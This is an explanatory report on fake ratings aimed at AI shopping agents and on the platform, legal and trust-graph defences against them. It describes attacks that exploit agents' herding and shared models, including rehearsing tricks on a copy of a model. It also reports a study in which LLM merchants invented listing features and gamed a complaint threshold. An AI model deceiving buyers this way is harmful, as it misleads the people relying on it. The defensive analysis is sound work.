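| Rise in the chance that a buyer picks the product | Extra sales | Extra earnings | Profit |
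|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | $250 | −$310 |
| 11.2 points | 112 | $560 | $0 |
| 50 points | 500 | $2,500 | $1,940 |

In the two-product shopping tests, a higher rating shifted people's choices by about 5 points and most models' choices by 30 to 80. A gain of 50 points would be harder to get on a page with many competitors, so the last row is a favourable case for the attacker.

The attack breaks even at 2,240 buyers with a 5-point shift, but at only 224 with a 50-point shift. Agents could therefore make the attack profitable for niche products and new software tools that have too few human buyers to cover its cost.

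The formula treats buyers as if they chose independently. An attack can earn more if early buyers influence later ones.

### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people have good reason to ignore their own information and copy those who chose before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone is rational. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives a simple version. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers investigate it one after another, and each investigation gives the right answer with probability p. Each buyer sees earlier buyers' choices but not their findings.

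1. Ann follows her own finding.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's choice what she found. If his finding is the opposite, the evidence is balanced and he follows his own.
3. If Ann and Bob both bought, Carol buys too, even if her own finding was bad, because it is outnumbered two to one.
4. Carol's purchase reveals nothing about her finding. The next buyer is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that.

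If each buyer's investigation is right with probability p, the cascade settles on the right choice with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). When p is 70%, that is about 84%, so the cascade would settle on the wrong choice about 16% of the time, even with a million buyers. If the buyers had shared their findings, later buyers would almost certainly have chosen correctly.

An attacker who fakes the first two purchases can start a cascade if later buyers believe the purchases are real. But such a cascade is fragile because it rests on the apparent findings of only two buyers. A single published test as reliable as one buyer's investigation could break it.

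A download count resembles this model because it shows only what people chose. Honest reviews describe buyers' experiences with a product, so they should eventually expose a bad one.

### Herding in people

The best-known experiment on such copying is Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in 2006 in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no download counts. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and saw the counts from their own. When people saw counts, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the researchers sorted the songs by downloads. The songs people liked best without counts rarely did badly, and the least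 liked rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

Salganik and Watts later reversed the popularity counts in a test with 12,207 participants. According to *Leading the Herd Astray*, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, although the best songs eventually recovered. One reason may be that people still listened before they downloaded. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the Music Lab data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

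A single false vote can also influence later ratings. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor describe a five-month experiment covering 101,281 comments on a news site, in which they randomly gave some new comments one false up-vote and others one false down-vote. The up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Readers largely corrected the false down-votes. MIT News reports that false up-votes led to herding on politics, culture and business but not on economics or IT, so the effect may not hold for every kind of product.

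### Herding in agents

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, there were separate worlds with and without recommendation counts. In the worlds with counts, each agent's recommendations were added to the counts that the next agent saw.

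To measure herding, they compared each song's share of recommendations with counts (p) and without them (q), using

D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

D is zero if the counts change nothing. On average, it was about nine times as high for agents as for the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and four times as high when they were sorted by popularity. In all 13 models, when the lists were sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did. An attacker who controlled those early choices might therefore have a lasting effect, though the experiment didn't include an attacker.

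People also corrected their mistakes more reliably than the agents. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity moved closer to the songs' underlying appeal in the second half of the experiment. With sorted lists, the agents showed almost no such improvement on average. They were more likely to read the early favourites and then assessed them more favourably, whereas people who had heard a song judged it for themselves.

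More capable models herded less. GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, departed from its independent choices more than eight times as much as people did from theirs. If that trend continues, newer models should herd less. The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, and all the agents in a world ran on the same model.

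Other studies found weaker herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that an earlier result was an artefact of telling agents how many others had chosen each answer, which made the purpose of the test obvious. When the agents discussed the question instead, herding shrank and sometimes disappeared. This objection is weaker for shopping, where ratings and download counts do tell agents what others chose. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents overreacted to private evidence that contradicted their beliefs, so they needed a stronger consensus before copying others. But a shopping agent often has no private evidence to weigh against a score.

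### When buyers share a model

Agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake even if they never see one another's choices. This shared reliance is called algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list.

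Suppose two firms choose in turn from the same candidates. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the same list. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm often gets the top name on an independent list, which can be worth more. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own rankings that both would choose to use, even though both would be better off if neither did.

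This result depends on scarcity, since only one firm can hire each candidate. It could apply to agents competing for the same few builders, but not to agents choosing software, which they can all install. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, found that using many algorithms gives better information than using one, provided that the one is only about as good as each of the many. Buyers might be safer all using the same model if it were much better than the rest at spotting false ratings.

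The main danger of monoculture for ratings is that attackers can rehearse. Suppose each trick an attacker thinks of has a 10% chance of working on a given model. If every buyer uses the same model, the attacker can try ten tricks on its own copy before paying for anything, and has a 65% chance of finding one that works on every buyer. If buyers are spread evenly over ten models with unrelated weaknesses, the best of the ten tricks will typically work on only two or three of the models. Attackers may also be able to rehearse cascades. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that tests of a single agent can predict how far a post will spread through a network of agents, if the tests measure how the agent reacts to the number of its contacts who have shared the post.

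Real models' weaknesses are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be because one wrong answer was more plausible than the others.

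Taking a vote among several models may therefore help less than it seems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. These are exam questions, though, and models could agree more or less often about products.

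### When agents write the next reviews

When agents' purchases count towards a product's popularity, a false rating can keep generating sales after the first round. In the example with a 5-point shift, the attack brought 50 extra sales and lost money. If each extra sale raises the sales count enough to bring another 0.6 sales on average, the total becomes 50/(1 − 0.6) = 125 extra sales, which earn $625 and cover the $560 cost. The 0.6 is invented, and the real figure could be much lower. Fake stars on GitHub, for example, attracted few genuine ones.

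Reviews by agents raise a further problem, because somebody has to use a product to know how well it works. A person who buys headphones usually listens to them before writing a review, but an agent never hears them. Unless its user gives it an opinion, the agent can report only details like the price and delivery date, or repeat claims from the product page and earlier reviews.

Ratings copied from others add no evidence, even when nobody means to deceive. If ninety agents copy the ratings of ten customers without testing anything, the record contains a hundred ratings but no more evidence than the original ten.

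Agents have first-hand experience of some services. An agent that pays for a translation can record how long it took and check whether any paragraphs are missing. But it might give an honest five stars to a calendar tool that works well while secretly copying the user's data.

People may also write fewer first-hand reviews as agents take over shopping. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people have less incentive to gather information themselves when they can get it from others. A user whose agent chooses well from existing ratings has little reason to try alternatives, and may never visit the page that asks for a review.

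False complaints would be especially hard to correct with too few first-hand reports. False praise at least brings in buyers, who can then complain. But if false complaints persuade every agent to avoid a good product, nobody buys it, so no new evidence contradicts the complaints. People corrected the false down-votes in the news-site experiment, but they could judge a comment just by reading it.

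### When the platform profits too

So far the attacker has been a seller, but the platform decides which products an agent sees first. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent that represented all consumers. The platform chose how much sellers' payments affected the ranking, which products got badges, and whether to add decoys (products that make another look better). The sellers chose how much to pay and how manipulative to make their descriptions. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error which choices earned them the most. The word "collusion" is misleading, because they never communicated or agreed on anything.

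Affonso measured consumers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the platform ranked by quality, because better sellers earned more per sale and could afford more persuasive descriptions. When the platform ranked by payment, a low-quality seller could buy a prominent place, where its manipulative description worked best. In a separate test, the sellers' behaviour still helped consumers when payments made up two-thirds of the ranking weight, and harmed them only when payments alone determined the ranking.

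Affonso's agent was a formula, not a language model, and the size of the harm depends heavily on its assumed biases. A top position could add up to 1.3 to a product's appeal, while differences in quality and price together added only about 0.15. Affonso based the position effect on tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figure works out to only about 59% in the model that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their own shopping data. When Affonso removed the biases, the extra harm from both sides learning at once almost disappeared. The total harm was still 15.1% when consumers overrode half of the agent's choices.

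The simulation left out ratings and popularity claims, so it doesn't show how much false ones would add. But it suggests that a platform that earns more by steering agents has little reason to make them harder to steer.

### What agents could check

Agents could also make false ratings less profitable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents may be able to search with less effort than people or know more about the products, and that either could increase competition. In seconds, an agent can read every review, compare several shops and check a product's specifications. Few people would do all that for a $25 purchase.

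Suppose the agents in the invented example buy only if a product scores well on five independent sites, and that each site takes 56 false ratings to manipulate. The attack then costs $2,800, more than the $2,500 that a 50-point shift earns. But this protection requires the sites to be independent. If all five show ratings from the same file supplied by the merchant, checking the other four gives no extra protection.

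*Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that ratings are less prone to herding when human buyers can learn about quality from other sources. Agents would get the same protection only if they looked for those sources, but in the simulated market described earlier, models often accepted the first offer they received.

Differences between models also limit what one trick can achieve. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models preferred different columns of the page, and after an update Gemini switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top. When another model rewrote a product's description to attract agents, sales rose significantly in only a quarter of the combinations of product category and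 model, though the largest rise was 23.6 points. Sellers who rely on wording or position would have to keep adjusting to each model. But higher ratings made all three models more likely to choose a product, so a seller who buys false ratings needs to know much less about which model customers use.

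## Platform rules that make false feedback costly

A false rating is profitable when it costs less than the extra sales bring in. Platforms have little control over how strongly agents respond to scores, but they can decide who may post a rating, how much posting costs, and how to penalize sellers who cheat.

### Proof of purchase

Platforms can verify that each rating comes from a real interaction. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a strict version in which the shop sends the review site a record of every sale and the site invites those buyers to post. An attacker therefore can't post reviews from a thousand free accounts that haven't bought anything.

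Purchase verification shows that somebody paid, but not who ultimately bore the cost, so the refunded purchases on Amazon passed it. It still made a fake review of the $25 product cost the seller $19.40, but most of that was the cost of making the product. A digital service costs almost nothing to produce, so by the same calculation a fake review of a $1 translation would cost only about 18 cents in tax and fees. Getting a free tool costs nothing. Agents use many cheap or free services, so proof of purchase will often protect them poorly.

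Real buyers' ratings can mislead in other ways too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the review platform Sitejabber of collecting ratings at the time of purchase, before buyers had received anything, and using them to inflate its clients' averages. Sellers can also merge the pages of two different products, so that one product shows the other's reviews. The CMA calls this "catalogue abuse".

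A strict purchase rule shuts out some honest reviewers, such as people who received the product as a gift. The CMA tells sites not to exclude them for that reason alone. Agents could follow the rule more easily than people do, because they can automatically attach a payment record to every rating.

### Deposits and fees

A platform could instead require reviewers to put down a deposit, which they lose if someone shows the rating was false. Xiong and colleagues proposed this for ERC-8004, with larger deposits for more influential ratings. The closest test involved sellers rather than reviewers. In a simulated market run by Lei and colleagues, optional warrants reduced sellers' false descriptions.

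Suppose reviewers forfeit a deposit when they lose a dispute, and disputes expose 30% of false reviews. To outweigh the average commission of $6.24 that some Amazon reviewers received, the deposit would have to exceed $6.24/0.3, or about $21. If 3% of honest reviewers lost a dispute by mistake, posting a review would cost an honest reviewer about 62 cents on average. Many would stop reviewing, since most people aren't paid to do it.

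Fees that rise with a rating's influence can also charge honest critics more than attackers. Suppose a rating costs $1 for every hundredth of a star by which it moves the mean. On the product with 40 ratings and a mean of 3.8, a false five would cost $2.93. An honest one-star rating would cost $6.83 because it is further from the mean, so the fee would discourage complaints most. Raising the mean to 4.5 would cost an attacker $70 in total, even if the product had 4,000 ratings and the attacker needed 5,600 false fives. With a flat charge per rating, the total would grow with the number of false ratings needed.

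### Limits on new accounts

Limiting how often a new account can post makes it harder to spread the account's cost over many ratings. If a $5 account can rate only five products instead of 100, it adds $1 to the cost of each rating instead of 5 cents. The 56 false fives in the running example would then cost $56 in accounts instead of $2.80.

Waiting periods are less effective because an attacker can open accounts early and let them age. The Facebook recruiters already accepted only people with a history of reviews, whose accounts would pass such limits. Osborne (2026) says in *Five Stars Only*, a Canadian report on the trade in fake reviews, that brokers have kept up with better detection by using more sophisticated ways to avoid it.

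Limits on new raters also hurt honest newcomers. In a market of newly launched agents, nearly every honest rater is new, so strict limits could leave hardly any ratings to count.

### Removal and warning labels

The CMA expects sites to remove fake reviews and then correct everything that depended on them, including ratings, review counts, rankings and AI summaries. It also suggests keeping a suspicious review out of the overall rating while the site investigates. That could stop fake reviews from affecting ratings much sooner, since Amazon typically deleted them long after the campaign had ended. Excluding an honest review by mistake also does less harm at this stage, because the site can restore it later.

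Removing fake reviews seems to hurt the sellers who use them, judging by Amazon's purge in March 2020. But banned sellers can escape their records by opening new accounts, and harsh penalties tempt sellers to frame their rivals by posting obviously fake reviews of the rivals' products.

The banner in the British shopping experiment showed that public warnings work on some human shoppers. The CMA suggests a more specific warning on the page of a seller that has benefited from fake reviews. Osborne also recommends warnings and lower search placement for cheats, but finds that general awareness campaigns do little.

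General caution does little for agents either, as Hou and colleagues found with their cautionary prompt. A warning about a particular seller gives an agent much more to act on, but an agent that relies on a merchant's product file probably won't see it, because the merchant has no reason to include it.

### Ranking without raw counts

A registry can also stop ranking entries by raw counts. This protects even an agent that installs the top result without checking anything. In the Music Lab experiment, people followed one another less when the songs weren't sorted by downloads, though nobody has shown how much an unsorted registry would help agents.

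The registry still has to rank skills somehow. It could use the number of separate paying customers, or the number of users who still run the skill after a month. Attackers would then fake those numbers, for example by running a skill on rented computers, but that costs more than sending 20,000 download requests. Letting sellers pay for a higher rank would be worse. The CMA treats it as misleading for a site to rank sellers partly on reviews while letting them improve their position by paying commissions.

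### Penalising sellers when nobody observes the truth

A seller's own description can be false too, and a platform often can't check it. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalties based only on complaints could restrain language models that write product listings as merchants. Instructions to be honest had failed when the models were under pressure to beat their rivals. With six wordings of the instruction, the models still had no basis for 43% to 93% of the features they added.

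In the simulation, the platform sees only each merchant's complaint rate, D. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. A merchant's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. It recovers a little each round and falls by

penalty = c × (1 + s × r) × max(0, D − τ)

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and τ is the complaint rate the platform tolerates, about 7.5% in the experiments. An honest merchant is not penalized if 5% of its buyers complain by mistake. A merchant with a complaint rate of 27.5% is penalized for the 20 percentage points above τ. With the slope s at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated merchant as for one with no reputation. Yang and colleagues included the slope because they expect buyers to question a trusted merchant less, and therefore to complain less when misled.

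The platform can estimate τ from the lowest complaint rates in the market, as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. It can't estimate s from complaints, because it doesn't know which buyers were misled, so s rests on an assumption.

The main tests used markets of 30 merchants with real product catalogues and four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Buyers followed a fixed rule that favoured more attractive listings and better reputations. An honest merchant kept this share of its sales:

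| Penalty rule | Sales kept by an honest merchant |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Fixed penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Three established reputation rules | 96% each |
| The new rule with τ set to zero | 89% |
| The new rule | 100% |

Combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was also lowest under the new rule with all four models. Its perfect score for honest sellers follows largely from the design, since the researchers set τ above the rate of mistaken complaints.

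The penalty alone hardly changed how often merchants lied. They lied less only when the software also added a feedback note to their instructions after their score fell. The note says that reputation and sales dropped, attributes the drop to the merchant's latest listing change, and ends "Reverse that specific change this round." It doesn't mention honesty. Merchants started lying again once their scores recovered, so a second version keeps reminding them.

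Yang and colleagues compared these merchants with others that faced no penalty and received a neutral note of similar length at the same moments. The share of invented claims was 57 and 62 percentage points lower with the penalty and the lasting reminder in the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower in the other two. A prompt that explained the link between false claims and lost sales worked less well, and about half of the added claims were still invented.

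They conclude that self-interest made the merchants honest, because the merchants lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But the note contains instructions for the merchant, and no group received it without also facing a penalty, so the merchants may simply have obeyed. In a real market, the merchant's owner controls its instructions and could delete the note.

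A separate test had language models act as buyers and choose between an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the false listing at least 95% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 80% of the time when the listing contained a single invented feature. The buyers saw features and prices but no reputation scores, so they had no reason to doubt either listing. The result shows that such buyers need protection, but the test did not examine whether a lower reputation score would protect them.

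The rule worked fairly well against merchants who tried to exploit it, though two of the established rules did about as well. Models told to lie just enough to stay under τ misjudged it, invented 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost their reputations, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A perfectly calculating liar would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or about 13% if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

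The simulation left out the attack that matters most here, a rival filing false complaints. Enough false complaints would push an honest merchant above the threshold τ, and the slope would then penalize the best-rated merchants most. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

### What the law bans

In the United States, the FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. As National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) summarises it, the rule bans:

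- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative
- reviews by a company's managers, employees or their close relatives that don't disclose the connection
- review sites that look independent but belong to a company whose products they review
- suppressing reviews through intimidation, or showing a selection and claiming that it represents them all
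- buying or selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and likes

The law firm Keller and Heckman puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each of the 56 false ratings of five separately, the total would be almost $3 million. The most profitable attack in the earlier example earned $1,940, so even one chance in 1,500 of paying that total would make it lose money on average.

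Enforcement has been much lighter than that. For over a year, the FTC's only significant action was sending warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. On the day it announced the letters, it vacated an earlier order against an AI company and found the company not responsible for fake reviews, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

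The first cases came in spring 2026. The FTC accused TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and rewarding customers for five-star reviews. The case also involved false health claims. The final order set a $4 million judgment but suspended all except $750,000 (MyChesCo, *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*). In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, alleging that it had posted five-star reviews of repair businesses that didn't exist. In November, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken shipping promises, and made misleading statements about supply chains (Newsroom America, 2026).

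In the UK, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) has banned fake reviews and hidden incentives since 6 April 2025. It also bans publishing reviews or scores in a misleading way, and selling services that help anyone do these things. One example in the CMA's guidance is asking customers to buy a product and refunding them after a positive review, which is how the Amazon sellers operated. The Act requires sites that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent and remove fakes. That duty matters because regulators can reach a platform more easily than an anonymous seller abroad.

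The CMA can decide cases without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* announced five investigations in March 2026. One concerns whether the food delivery company Just Eat's rating system inflated some restaurants' stars, and another whether Autotrader and Feefo left one-star reviews out of the ratings. In October, *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported that all five were still in progress. The CMA had imposed over £11.8 million in fines since April, all in other cases. Its advice may have achieved more so far. Of the 54 review publishers it wrote to, 90% made changes, though that doesn't show how many fake reviews disappeared.

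EU law has banned submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022, under amendments to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable steps to check. When national authorities act together against a cross-border violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned.

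### Whether misleading an agent counts

Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect people who read reviews. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) says UK consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision, but it also says agents raise new questions about whether the current framework is fit for purpose.

The ban on fake reviews probably still applies when AI agents, rather than people, read the reviews. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a fake review as one that purports to reflect "a person's genuine experience" but doesn't, and it makes posting one unfair in all circumstances. A regulator therefore shouldn't have to prove that a human read it. The definition fits less well when an agent writes the review, because an agent's honest report on a translation service isn't a person's experience. A false report may not count as a fake review if it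 is clearly labelled as an agent's.

False popularity counts are harder to fit into the law. The UK's ban covers information derived from or influenced by reviews, which usually excludes download counts. The FTC's ban on fake influence covers social media, and it is unclear whether a GitHub star or a ClawHub download qualifies. A regulator could fall back on general rules against misleading consumers, but those depend on how an average consumer would decide. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) raises, but does not answer, the question of whether that test and the related idea of a "transactional decision" will still be appropriate when agents do the buying.

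So far, regulators have mostly addressed the companies that supply or use agents. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and let customers control how much the agent does on its own. The statement didn't cover sellers who mislead the agent. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* (2026) reports that EU regulators have also been setting out how existing rules may apply to agents.

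### What a platform would have to publish

An agent can read figures that most shoppers would skip. Take the running example after an attacker has added 56 false fives from new, free accounts. The page shows 4.5 stars from 96 ratings. A platform could also publish the following, with the number of removals invented for illustration:

| Figure | In the example | What an agent could learn |
|---|---|---|
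| Distribution | 68 fives, 16 fours, 6 threes, 4 twos, 2 ones | Little, since many honest products have mostly top marks |
| Verified ratings | 40 of 96, with a mean of 3.8 | The unverified ratings account for the whole rise to 4.5 |
| Account ages | 56 accounts under 30 days old, all giving five stars | Many of the fives may have a common source |
| Removals | 30 positive reviews and 1 negative one in the past year | Somebody has probably bought praise for this product before |

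If the seller had used refunded purchases by people with long review histories, every rating would come from a verified purchase and an old account. Only the removal of ratings could then reveal the manipulation, and it would probably come too late to protect the first buyers. The platform should count removed positive and negative ratings separately, because removed complaints may mean that a rival attacked the product. The platform also needs to supply these figures itself, because a merchant could falsify them as easily as the score.

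EU law requires traders that show reviews to say whether and how they check that reviewers are real customers, but not to publish the results of those checks for each product. The CMA suggests letting users see each reviewer's public history, though it warns sites not to leave policing to users. That history can also reveal a reviewer's illnesses or religion through their purchases. Totals for each product reveal much less, but even a total can point to one person when a product has only four ratings. A platform could withhold the totals until a product has 20 ratings, but new products are the cheapest to attack, so agents would lack the totals where they need them most.

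Publishing these figures also helps attackers. If agents start to ignore accounts under 30 days old, attackers will use older ones, though this still makes attacks more expensive if older accounts cost more. Attackers learn little from removal totals, because they can already check whether their own reviews are still up. The patterns that trigger a removal would help them more, so the platform has good reason to keep those patterns secret.

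Platforms may not want to publish removals. A platform that catches many fakes would report more removals than one that hardly looks for them, so a buyer or agent comparing the two could easily choose the wrong one.

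## Trust calculated from the buyer's own connections

Most rating systems show every buyer the same score, so a false rating can mislead all of them. Each buyer's agent can instead calculate its own trust scores, starting from parties it already trusts. The agent then trusts a stranger only if a chain of trusted parties leads to it, so an attacker gains little by having its own accounts praise one another.

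### Why extra accounts don't help

Such systems use a trust graph in which every link has a capacity, which is how much one participant trusts another, for example in dollars. The maximum flow from a buyer to a seller is the most trust that can travel along all the paths between them combined without exceeding any link's capacity. The system lets the buyer risk no more than this amount.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to accounts that an attacker controls. The attacker sets the capacity of the links among its own accounts to 1,000. Every path from an honest agent to one of these accounts must cross one of the two links, so at most 10 + 10 = 20 units of trust can get through. The limit stays at 20 even if the attacker adds 10,000 accounts. It rises only if honest agents extend more trust.

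Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem covers only symmetric scores, so it doesn't apply to a flow, which depends on where the calculation starts. In the earlier example, trader B copied the whole market, and no symmetric formula could distinguish the copy C′ from the top trader C. But a buyer who starts from trader A can reach the copies only through B, so the flow to C′ can't exceed the flow to B. Stannat and colleagues note that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof.

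Maximum flow limits how much a buyer can risk on each account, but not necessarily on all of them together. If the attacker has ten accounts behind the two links, each account has a flow of 20, and ten separate payments of 20 would put 200 at risk. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes this weakness in earlier systems, where Sybil accounts scored almost as well as the attacker's main account and could all vote. A system can fix this by using up some of a link's capacity whenever a vote or payment crosses it.

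### EigenTrust

EigenTrust produces a public score but starts from a few participants trusted in advance. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users offered fake files. It works like this:

1. For every other user j, user i subtracts bad downloads from good ones and counts negative results as zero. Dividing by the total gives c_ij, the share of i's trust that goes to j.
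2. The pre-trusted users start with all the trust, divided into shares p_j.
3. The algorithm repeatedly recalculates each user's score t_j from everyone else's:

new t_j = (1 − a) × Σ c_ij t_i + a × p_j

4. It stops when the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

A user's score is the share of time a random walker would spend with that user. At each step, the walker jumps back to a pre-trusted user with probability a, and otherwise moves to another user chosen in proportion to the current user's trust in them. Without the jumps, a walker that entered a ring whose members trusted only one another would never leave. If a is 10%, it stays for ten steps on average. Tran and colleagues point out that a ring can therefore still multiply its score by up to 1/a, which is ten in this case.

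In simulations of about a hundred users, 40% of them malicious, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to 10%. Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to honest users' mistakes. Subtler attackers did better:

- When malicious users sent genuine files half of the time, 28% of all downloads were fake.
- When some accounts sent only genuine files and passed their trust to accomplices, about 500 genuine uploads were enough to get 5,000 fakes downloaded. That was twice as many as the same effort achieved without this division of labour.

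Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust doesn't address a user who sends a virus once in every hundred files. They considered this a minor problem because people mostly shared music and video. The problem is serious for agents that install software, since a tool that stole from one user in a hundred would keep an excellent score.

### SumUp and Bazaar

SumUp, Tran and colleagues' system, collects votes along paths to a trusted collector, and each vote uses one unit of capacity on every link it crosses. If every link could carry only one vote, a collector with three links would receive at most three votes. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector hands out roughly as many tickets as it expects votes, and each user keeps one and passes the rest outward. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that crossed it plus one. Where the tickets have run out,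 an attacker can cast one vote for each link it has from an honest user.

On real networks from YouTube and Flickr with 100 simulated attack links, SumUp let in about one false vote per link. It collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. It did much worse when one of the collector's own four links led to the attacker, who cast 800 false votes against 400 honest ones. After the collector marked these votes as false, the attacker cast only 97 in the next round. This requires a collector that can recognise false votes.

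Tran and colleagues also ran SumUp on past votes from the news site Digg, with Digg's founder as the vote collector. For about 0.5% of popular articles, SumUp accepted fewer than half of the votes. They inspected 30 of these articles and found signs of manipulation in about half, such as many voters who had registered that day, so a low share of accepted votes is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

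Bazaar applies maximum flow to purchases. Post, Shah and Mislove, in *Bazaar* (2011), cite an eBay seller who used 260 accounts to steal over $717,000. Their system builds links from completed sales, so two sales for $5 and $10 create a link of $15 between buyer and seller. Before each new purchase, the marketplace checks that the maximum flow between the two covers the price. If not, it can block the sale or require escrow. If so, it puts that much capacity on hold until the buyer reports back:

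| Buyer's feedback | Capacity on hold | Direct link between buyer and seller |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Restored | Grows by the price |
| Neutral or none | Restored | Unchanged |
| Negative | Lost for good | Unchanged |

The hold stops a seller from taking hundreds of orders before the first complaint arrives. A group of cheats can steal no more than the value of its links with honest users, however many accounts it has.

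Fraud can still be profitable under Bazaar. A seller with a 10% margin who completes $10,000 of honest sales earns $1,000 and may then be able to take another $10,000 without delivering anything. Bazaar does stop the seller from repeating this under a new name, because the new account has no links.

Bought reviews weaken the guarantee. A reviewer who praises a seller in exchange for a refund also creates a link, which puts the reviewer on the attacker's side. The limit then includes every link between honest users and that reviewer. Post and colleagues argue that false praise puts the reviewer's own links at risk, but someone who wants a free product may not care. *Iolaus*, by Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, describes a later system for rating sites that also tries to reduce the effect of bought ratings.

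A buyer who reports fraud also permanently loses capacity on their own links, whereas neutral feedback would restore it. Post and colleagues intended this to discourage false complaints, but it discourages true ones too.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 8.9 million feedback records from eBay's UK site. It wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of good purchases, depending on the category. The test left out users with fewer than five transactions, who would have had the most trouble. They also estimate that Bazaar would have flagged £164,791 of sales that ended in negative feedback, or 36% of all such sales. They got this figure by adding up each seller's negative sales in excess of its positive ones, without running the flow check. Some of the buyers who left negative feedback were probably disappointed rather than defrauded.

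### AgentValve

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues presented in October 2026, adapts Bazaar to markets of AI agents that have no operator. It is a program on a blockchain through which agents pay one another:

1. The buyer's software finds one or more paths of trust to the provider. The program checks them, so the buyer doesn't have to trust whoever did the search.
2. The program pays the provider at once and reserves the same amount of capacity on the links along the way.
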